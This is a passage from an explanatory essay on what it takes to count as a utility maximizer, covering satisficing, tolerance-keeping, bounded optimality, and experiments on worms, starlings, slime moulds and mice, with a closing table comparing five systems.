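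A table could still store the information, but it would need a column for every version of the game. If thirty features of the game can each be changed independently, there are more than a billion versions. A system of ordinary size that adapts sensibly to changes nobody prepared it for is therefore much more likely to be comparing outcomes than looking up answers.

### Good enough

Some systems represent outcomes and select among them without looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called a system a *satisficer* if it accepts the first option above some threshold. Suppose someone is looking for a flat and scores each one from 0 to 100. If the available flats would score 55, 64, 72 and 91, in the order of viewing, a satisficer with a threshold of 70 takes the third without seeing the fourth.

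We can describe this person as maximizing a utility function that assigns 1 to every flat that scores at least 70 and 0 to the rest. This description fits, but it implies that the person doesn't care whether a flat scores 72 or 91, which is probably false.

A better description includes the effort of looking, measured in points. With a threshold of *t*, seeing one more flat improves the score by an average of (100 − *t*)²/200 points, counting flats below the threshold as no improvement. The best threshold is the one at which this average improvement equals the effort of a viewing. At a threshold of 70 the average improvement is 4.5 points, so if each viewing takes 4.5 points' worth of effort, nobody can do better than this satisficer. If each viewing takes only half a point's worth, the best threshold is 90. Someone who still stopped at 70 would average 83.3 points after subtracting effort,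 compared with 90 points for someone using the best threshold.

So a satisficer can be an as-if maximizer. We can test whether it is more than that by changing the cost of viewing flats. If the person raises their threshold when viewings get cheaper, they are weighing the cost against the chance of finding a better flat. If they keep it at 70, that threshold only happened to suit the original cost.

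### Keeping things within tolerance

On another view, people mostly act to keep what they perceive, including their own feelings, within limits they can tolerate, rather than to maximize anything. A thermostat similarly keeps a room within a range of temperatures. Critics often ask what such a person does when several options keep everything within those limits, or when none does.

Suppose a tenant wants the room to be between 18 and 22 degrees and the heating to cost at most $10 a day.

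| Heating | Temperature | Cost at the usual price | Cost at half price | Cost at double price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 21 | $12 | $6 | $24 |
| Half | 19 | $8 | $4 | $16 |
| Off | 15 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At the usual price, only half heating is within both limits. At half price, full heating is also within them, and the view doesn't determine which of the two the tenant will choose. At double price, every option breaks a limit. Half heating costs $6 too much, and no heating leaves the room 3 degrees too cold. If the tenant turns the heating off, we can say they would rather be 3 degrees too cold than $6 over budget. If they make such trade-offs consistently, we can represent their choices with a utility function that subtracts an amount for each degree and each dollar outside the limits.

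But people may not make these choices consistently. They could leave the heating alone whenever it is within both limits, and otherwise deal with whichever problem they notice first. Defenders of the view also argue that people can compare two options without ranking everything, by following the most specific rule that fits the situation and thinking consciously only when two rules conflict. Someone who does this could have gaps in their preferences, like the job seeker who couldn't rank music against accounting.

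The reply therefore shows that the view is incomplete without an account of what people do in these cases, but it doesn't show that the account must involve maximizing. An ordinary thermostat handles both cases without comparing any outcomes. It leaves the switch alone while the temperature is within its range, and it keeps the heater on when the room is too cold, even if the heater can't warm the room enough.

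### Doing the best with limited computation

A chess program that looks four moves ahead may win a pawn and lose its queen on the fifth move. It compares outcomes but doesn't always choose the best move. People have similar limits. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes decision field theory, a model of human decision-making that Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. In this model, a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of their options. Each consequence they consider adds weight to one option or another, and they choose the first option whose weight reaches a threshold.

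In the essay's example, option A yields 200 units of utility in one state and −200 in another, while option B yields −500 in the first state and 500 in the second. If the first state has a probability of 60%, A has an expected utility of 40 and B of −100, so A is better by 140. In a simplified version of the model, the person thinks of one state at a time, the first state 60% of the time. Each thought counts in favour of whichever option is better in that state, and the person chooses an option once it is ahead by a fixed number of thoughts. The last column adds the utility lost through wrong choices to the utility lost by thinking, assuming each thought reduces utility by 1 unit.

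| Lead needed to decide | Chance of choosing A | Average number of thoughts | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 57 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 | 35 |
| 10 | 98% | 48 | 51 |

The best lead is five, although it means choosing the worse option 12% of the time. If each thought meant losing 5 units, deciding after the first one would be best. A program is *boundedly optimal* if no other program that could run on the same hardware would do better on average in the same environment. Someone who always waits for a lead of five is boundedly optimal, at least among people who decide by counting thoughts.

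The essay grants that all of this might result from a lack of computing power, but argues that utility functions are still a misleading way to think about people. A commenter replies that a person's true utility function may be hopelessly complicated, but that we can often predict people well by assuming they have a much simpler one and make a reasonably good attempt to maximize it within their limits. Both can be right, because a model can predict how shoppers respond to prices without describing how they hesitate between two coats.

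A limited searcher can reasonably count as a maximizer if it compares outcomes and makes good use of the computation it has. But we have to determine its limits without looking at its choices. Otherwise we could say that the twitching robot's hardware allows only twitching, and since no program it could run would do better, it would be boundedly optimal for any goal. We can test whether a system really searches by relaxing its limits. If we give the chess program time to look six moves ahead, it should stop losing its queen for a pawn, while the lookup table will play the same moves however long it has.

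## Which living things meet the conditions

We can give a chess program more time or edit its goal and see what changes. This is much harder to do with animals, so biologists have mostly tested whether an animal's choices are consistent. One of the simplest animals they have tested is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons.

### A worm between two foods

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) used suction to hold each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid. Worms grow quickly on the bacteria in one stream and somewhat more slowly on those in the other. The worm's head swung from side to side, as it does during crawling, so the worm could feed from both streams. Electrodes recorded each pump, a contraction of the throat that swallows a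 little liquid and any bacteria in it.

Pumps serve as the worm's money. If a stream contains twice as many bacteria per drop, each bacterium takes half as many pumps to swallow, so its price in pumps is half as high. Suppose a worm makes 600 pumps in a stream of density 1 and 400 in a stream of density 3, swallowing 600 units of the first food and 1,200 of the second. If it had made all 1,000 pumps in one stream, it would have swallowed 1,000 units of the first food or 3,000 of the second. This budget limits the worm even if the worm doesn't know about it, because each pump can be made in only one stream. Some worms pump faster than others, so the researchers compared shares of pumps instead of totals.

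Researchers tested seven combinations of food densities on 203 worms, about half of which had lived with both foods for a day beforehand. The worms used a larger share of their pumps on the better food when it was denser relative to the worse food. When the better food was dilute enough, they used most of their pumps on the worse one. The worms' average choices did not violate GARP, the consistency test for purchases.

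But each worm faced only one combination, for 12 minutes, so the experiment couldn't test whether any single worm's choices were consistent. It tested the averages of groups of 6 to 28 worms, which can be consistent even if the individual worms are not. If every worm divided its pumps at random, about half of each group's pumps would go to each food, and a shopper who always spends half the budget on each good never violates GARP. The worms' averages changed with the food densities, so they weren't choosing at random, but this is evidence that worms respond to density, not that any single worm is consistent.

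The seven combinations are also an easy test. Katzen and colleagues calculated that if the seven shares were random numbers between 0 and 1, they would pass 87% of the time. Random shares would pass only 6% of the time with a set of 11 combinations that other researchers have used with people. Katzen and colleagues did not try this harder test on worms, but they fitted a curve to the relation between density and choice and calculated that worms following it would pass at least 98% of the time.

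The shape of the curve almost guarantees this. Katzen and colleagues prove that a chooser with two goods never violates GARP if it never spends a smaller share of its budget on a good when that good gets relatively cheaper. The shopper who failed the test didn't meet this condition. On Monday, when an orange cost twice as much as an apple, he spent 6 of his 8 on oranges. On Tuesday, when an orange cost half as much as an apple, he spent only 2. He would have passed if he had spent at least as much on oranges on Tuesday as on Monday.

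A worm can follow such a rule by bending its head further towards the side with the better or denser food. The worms pumped at about the same rate in both streams, so their choices came almost entirely from how long their heads stayed on each side. Katzen and colleagues suggest that some sensory neurons cut a bend short when the food gets worse and others extend it when the food gets better. They recorded from one of these neurons, and its activity tracked neither the value of the foods nor the utility of the mixture the worms chose. So a utility function represents the worms' average choices, but there is no evidence yet that anything in the worm compares one mixture with another.

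Worms also trade food against effort. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) used an antibiotic to make bacteria grow into long filaments, which are as nutritious as normal bacteria but take more pumps of the throat to eat. They put the two foods at opposite ends of a small maze. When the densities were equal, about 55% of the worms on food were on the normal bacteria after an hour. The worms were indifferent when the filaments were 1.5 times as dense as the normal bacteria, and preferred the filaments at twice the density. The researchers used this point of indifference to correctly predict two others with the same ratio of densities. They traced the preference for normal bacteria to how often worms left each patch. A worm that tends to leave when eating is hard work will spend more time on easier food without comparing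 the two patches.

### The same worm with circular preferences

With other options, *C. elegans* can have circular preferences. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with a different attractive odour or salt on each side, and counted how many went to each. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, yet preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

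Such cycles were rare. The researchers tested 28 options, almost all of them doses of seven substances, in all 378 possible pairs. The data were good enough to classify 351 of the 3,276 possible triples. Of the 243 classified triples that involved three different substances, about seven (3%) were full cycles. If a coin toss decided the preferred option in each pair, a quarter of all triples would be cycles. Iwanir and colleagues caution that the percentage depends heavily on which substances are in the set.

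These results also come from groups, and a group can have circular preferences when none of its members do. Suppose a third of the worms rank three odours A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. To rule this out, the researchers gave the minority of worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole instead of diacetyl the same choice again. If those worms had ranked trimethylthiazole higher, they should have gone back to it, but most went to diacetyl.

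Worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but they preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. This happened because diacetyl changes how worms respond to trimethylthiazole. When there was a little diacetyl in the air, trimethylthiazole attracted them less, and when there was a moderate amount, they avoided it. Trimethylthiazole in the air had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl.

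The worm can satisfy GARP in one experiment and still show circular preferences in another because the two experiments test for different inconsistencies. Katzen and colleagues varied the amounts of the same two foods. With only two goods, a chooser can't violate GARP unless two of its choices directly contradict each other, so this experiment couldn't reveal a cycle through three goods. Iwanir and colleagues compared many substances, but they didn't have the worms divide a budget among them.

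We could remove the circle by dividing one option in two, as Maurice did with staying at home. We would count trimethylthiazole with diacetyl in the air as a different option from trimethylthiazole without it. On Broome's view, this is legitimate only if the difference is a good reason for a different preference. The presence of diacetyl might be such a reason for a worm if the mixture of odours were a sign of bad food.

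Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization in chemosensory pathways*, tested this idea in a similar case. They looked at whether adding a third odour changes worms' preference between two others. In most combinations it did not. But butanone weakened the worms' preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine and reversed their preference for isoamyl alcohol over pyrazine. When the researchers put benzaldehyde and butanone in the same spot, worms found it more attractive than benzaldehyde alone. This suggests that the worms were not avoiding benzaldehyde because the two odours occur together in something harmful, which would have been a good reason to avoid it.

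Cohen and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from a limitation of the worm's nervous system. One of its neurons senses butanone, benzaldehyde and isoamyl alcohol but not pyrazine, so butanone interferes with only one side of the choice. Mutant worms with two neurons of this type changed their preferences at lower concentrations of butanone, as this explanation predicts. Worms seem to have no good reason for preferences that depend on which odours share a neuron.

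### Starlings with different reserves

Preferences can also change because the animal's state has changed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give the example of someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences aren't inconsistent, because the person's state changed between choices. Experimenters can describe the options to people, but animals have to learn about them by trying them, which means eating if the options are food. Animals trained with different options may therefore differ in hunger when the test begins.

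The researchers offered starlings a larger amount of food after a longer delay or a smaller amount after a shorter one. Both options gave half a unit of food per second of delay. For example, the larger option could be 5 units after 10 seconds and the smaller 2 units after 4 seconds. But the starlings also had to wait 60 seconds between trials. If we count that wait, the larger option is better, giving 4.3 units a minute in this example, compared with 1.9 for the smaller.

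During training, the birds also encountered a decoy, a third option with a worse ratio of food to delay than either of the others. One of the two decoys used gave less food over time, so birds ate less when they trained with it. Six starlings tended to choose the larger amount more often after training with this poorer decoy. The effect disappeared in a second group of six, when the researchers gave extra food to make up for the difference between the decoys. Without the second group, it would have looked as if an irrelevant option had changed the birds' preferences.

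With so few birds, neither result is strong evidence. The effect in the first group narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and the second group, with six birds, may have been too small to show a real effect. A further experiment provides better support. The researchers replaced the decoys with extra food to reproduce the difference in how much the birds ate. The birds again chose the larger amount more often when they had eaten less, and the difference was clearly significant.

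Schuck-Paim and colleagues think that hunger may also explain some earlier reports of inconsistent animals. In one experiment, grey jays could take one raisin from a short way inside a tube or three from further inside another, where the risk was presumably greater. Jays that had previously chosen between two single raisins were more willing to take the risk than jays that had chosen between one raisin and three. But the first group had collected about 25 raisins by then and the second about 62, so the first group may have needed food more. This is a conjecture, because nobody had equalized the jays' stores before the test.

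The researchers do not claim that an animal's state explains every inconsistency. They also admit that its effects are hard to predict, since hungrier animals waited longer for a larger reward in some experiments and less time in others. If we may assume whatever change of state fits the data, we can explain away any inconsistency, just as we can if we may redescribe the outcomes. The starling study avoids this problem because the researchers changed the birds' food intake themselves and measured how this affected their preferences when there were no decoys.

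### Slime moulds and a third option

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that spreads towards food through a network of tubes. It has no neurons, but the review *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that it consistently chooses the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as calories, temperature or light. *Decision-making without a brain* (Reid, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) found that it can also compare two options by sampling each repeatedly.

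Latty and Beekman (2010) found, in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, that a slime mould's preferences change with the number of options. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose the better of two foods much more often when a third food, which they liked less than either, was also available. If each food had a fixed value for the slime mould, a third food might take some choices away from the other two, but it shouldn't make the mould choose the best one more often. Hunger doesn't obviously explain the shift, since the moulds were starved in both cases.

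*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) offers an explanation based on how the tubes grow. A tube thickens as more fluid flows through it, and a thicker tube carries more fluid, so a small early lead for one food can grow until the organism firmly commits to it. In the paper's mathematical model, the organism spreads itself almost evenly over all the foods if this feedback is too weak, and often commits to a worse food that happened to get an early lead if it is too strong. The best strength is in between and increases with the number of options.

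Feedback that is too strong for a choice between two foods can therefore be about right for a choice among three. Adding a poor third food would then make the slime mould choose the best food more often, as it did in the experiment. The model is general, and the researchers did not fit it to the slime mould's choices, but it can also explain a difference between species. House-hunting ants of the genus *Temnothorax* have much weaker feedback, and their preferences stay stable when experimenters add options.

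Animals with brains also tend to choose more consistently when the choice is simple. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017) let 15 mice choose between water dispensers that differed either in how much water they gave or in how often they gave any. The mice chose consistently, and adding a poor third option did not change their preference between the other two. The researchers note that, with one exception, earlier experiments had found inconsistent choices only when the options differed in more than one respect, such as the size of a reward and the delay before it.

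An animal can pass a test in which the options differ in only one respect just by preferring more to less. It needs something like a utility function when it has to weigh more food against a longer wait, and the evidence for consistency is weakest in those choices. The worms in the two-stream experiments did weigh the quality of food against its density, so their average choices are better evidence than those of the mice, though the problems with groups and random choices still apply.

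### Consistent, reasoned or fit

Alex Kacelnik, one of the researchers in the starling study, distinguishes three meanings of "rational". Economists usually call choices rational when they are consistent, philosophers and psychologists when they result from good reasoning, and biologists when they promote fitness, roughly the number of descendants an organism and its relatives leave. Bateson (2010) notes that people apply the word both to how an animal chooses and to the results of its choices. Katzen and colleagues claim only that worms choose consistently, and point out that none of the three kinds of rationality requires either of the others.

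An animal can consistently choose what is bad for it. Researchers have reversed worms' food preferences by pairing the less preferred food with cocaine or methamphetamine, and a worm with a reversed preference could still pass every test of consistency. Inconsistent choices can also be good for an animal. *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) discusses an example from Kacelnik and his colleagues, in which animals sometimes take the option that yields less food to find out whether it has changed. This can make their choices look intransitive, but it lets them notice when the poorer option improves.

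Natural selection favours whatever increases fitness, but the worms' choices don't support the idea that fitness is the utility function all organisms maximize, at least if we measure fitness by growth. Worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the other. In a simple model where growth depends on this rate and on the food's density, a pump in the better food adds more growth unless the other food is at least 1.16 times as dense. A worm that maximized growth would therefore make all its pumps in one stream, except at exactly that ratio, when the streams would be equally good.

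Instead, the worms fed from both streams. They may have gained something else by doing so, such as a mix of nutrients or information about the other stream. They may also have been unable to keep their heads on one side, though some groups nearly did. Katzen and colleagues have no evidence yet that the worms maximize a broader combination of such benefits.

Evolutionary psychologists often say that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. For their ancestors that was nearly always the sea, but near a town it may be a street lamp, and the hatchlings crawl inland and die. Selection favoured the habit because it used to lead to the sea. A hatchling doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, so by the definition of Kenton and colleagues it isn't an agent that pursues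 fitness.

Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, observe that psychologists first took their standards of rationality from logic, probability theory and statistics, and ask which standards suit the choices of animals whose minds evolved. Fitness helps us guess which adaptations an animal has. For example, biologists who study foraging assume that an animal gathers energy as fast as it can. Fitness is a worse guide to what the animal will do in surroundings its ancestors never met, such as those of many laboratory experiments.

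### The objection from living things

If most organisms fail strict conditions for being a utility maximizer, we might blame the conditions instead of the organisms. We can set out this objection as follows:

1. Living things are the standard cases of goal-directed systems.
2. A sound definition must include the standard cases.
3. Strict conditions for being a utility maximizer exclude most living things.
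4. So strict conditions make a bad definition.

Many biologists would accept the first premise. *On Having No Head* treats the slime mould as a starting point for understanding goal-directed activity at every level from cells to whole organisms. *Continual decision-making dynamics across biological organisms* describes decision-like behaviour in single-celled paramecia and in pea plants, and *Decision Making in Plants* argues for a functional analogy between plants, bacteria and other brainless organisms. But these works challenge the usual view that decisions require a brain. Pigeons and people are standard cases because almost everyone agrees that they have goals. Whether pea plants do is a question a definition should help us decide, so we can't reject a definition merely because it excludes them.

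The second premise allows some exceptions. Many people once counted whales as fish, but biologists exclude them because whales have more in common with other mammals. But a definition of "bird" that excluded sparrows would be about something other than birds. So a definition of goal-directed systems that excluded pigeons and people would need a very strong justification.

Whether the third premise is true depends on which condition we apply. Even people don't qualify if a maximizer must never make inconsistent choices, because they choose inconsistently in Allais's gambles. If a goal only has to predict the system's behaviour better than a random guess, almost every animal qualifies to some degree.

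Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if every goal-directed system is a utility maximizer, because the first premise is about goal-directed systems and the third is about utility maximizers. There are good reasons to deny that assumption. For example, a satisficer looking for a flat has a goal but isn't looking for the best flat.

The slime mould is another example. Suppose it chooses the better of two foods 70% of the time, but when we add a third, worse food, it chooses the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The ratio of best to second-best choices rises from just over two to eight, so the slime mould doesn't give each food a fixed value. Either way, we can predict its choices better by assuming that it seeks the best food than by guessing at random. By the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, the gain is 0.08 nats with two foods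 and 0.46 with three, so the slime mould has a goal even though its preferences depend on which foods are available.

If a system can have goals without being a utility maximizer, evidence that it has goals isn't enough to predict that it will behave like a maximizer. People who want to use the theory would have to test separately whether the system keeps its preferences when options are added, or whether it equalizes marginal returns.

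Another reply is that maximizing is an ideal that living things approach by degrees, just as drawn circles approximate the definition of a circle without being perfectly round. We can measure how close they come. For instance, we can use Afriat's index to measure how consistent a buyer's choices are, or compare the food a pigeon collected with the most it could have collected.

A system can come close to the ideal without trying. Random choices pass the seven-combination test for worms 87% of the time, and a bird that divides its pecks evenly between Prelec's two interval keys gets over 99% of the maximum. So we have to compare the system's score with what it would get by chance or by following a simple habit. An ideal is also a poor description of a system that moves away from it with practice, even if we can still measure the distance. Two pigeons, for example, started close to maximizing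 and drifted towards matching.

A third reply is that the inconsistencies may vanish once we take the animal's internal state into account. This probably works for the starlings. We could also remove the circularity in the worms' preferences by counting the present sensitivity of a worm's neurons as part of its state. But the other odour on offer changes that sensitivity, so we would be giving each menu its own ranking. That would make any pattern of choices consistent, as it did for the guest choosing slices of cake.

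A starling's energy reserves are different because experimenters can change them without changing the menu. They can then find out how reserves affect preferences and use this to predict choices from other menus. This reply can therefore show that some apparently inconsistent animals are consistent, but only if we can identify the relevant state without looking at the choices we want to explain. It doesn't yet work for the slime mould, because nobody in this debate has identified a state that would explain how a third food affects its choices.

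The objection is therefore a good reason not to define having goals as maximizing utility. That definition would exclude the slime mould and the pigeon, even though attributing goals to them helps us predict what they do. But "utility maximizer" is a narrower term, so it can still have strict conditions.

### Five systems compared

Before applying the conditions to a system, we have to decide what its utility function is about. Otherwise, every system would maximize something, as the twitching robot does. In the table, we use food for the bacterium, worm and pigeon, money for the person, and keeping the room near the set temperature for the thermostat.

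The bacterium is one like *E. coli*, which swims towards nutrients by changing direction less often while their concentration is rising. This requires it to compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago, but does not require it to compare the outcomes of different movements. "Open" means that none of the experiments discussed so far settles the question.

The thermostat does better than the pigeon in several rows because it has only two actions and one thing to keep track of. It can't make the pigeon's mistake of dividing its time badly between two sources. A system can meet some of the conditions because its situation is simple, even if it isn't good at maximizing.

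| Condition | Bacterium | Worm | Pigeon | Person | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its choices are consistent | Open | Group averages are with two foods, but not with some odours | Open | Often, but not in Allais's gambles | Yes |
| It equalizes marginal returns | Open | No, it feeds from both streams when one gives more food per pump | No, when one key has a ratio schedule and the other an interval schedule | Rarely in the money-machine experiments | Doesn't apply, as it has one heater |
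| The goal predicts it better than a random guess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The goal predicts it better than a simple rule | Probably not | No, a rule for turning its head does better | No, matching does better on mixed schedules | Depends on the task | About equally well |
| It gets as much as it could | Open | No | No, on mixed schedules | Rarely in the money-machine experiments | Yes, with a working heater |
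| It compares outcomes before acting | No | No evidence that it does | Open | Sometimes | No |
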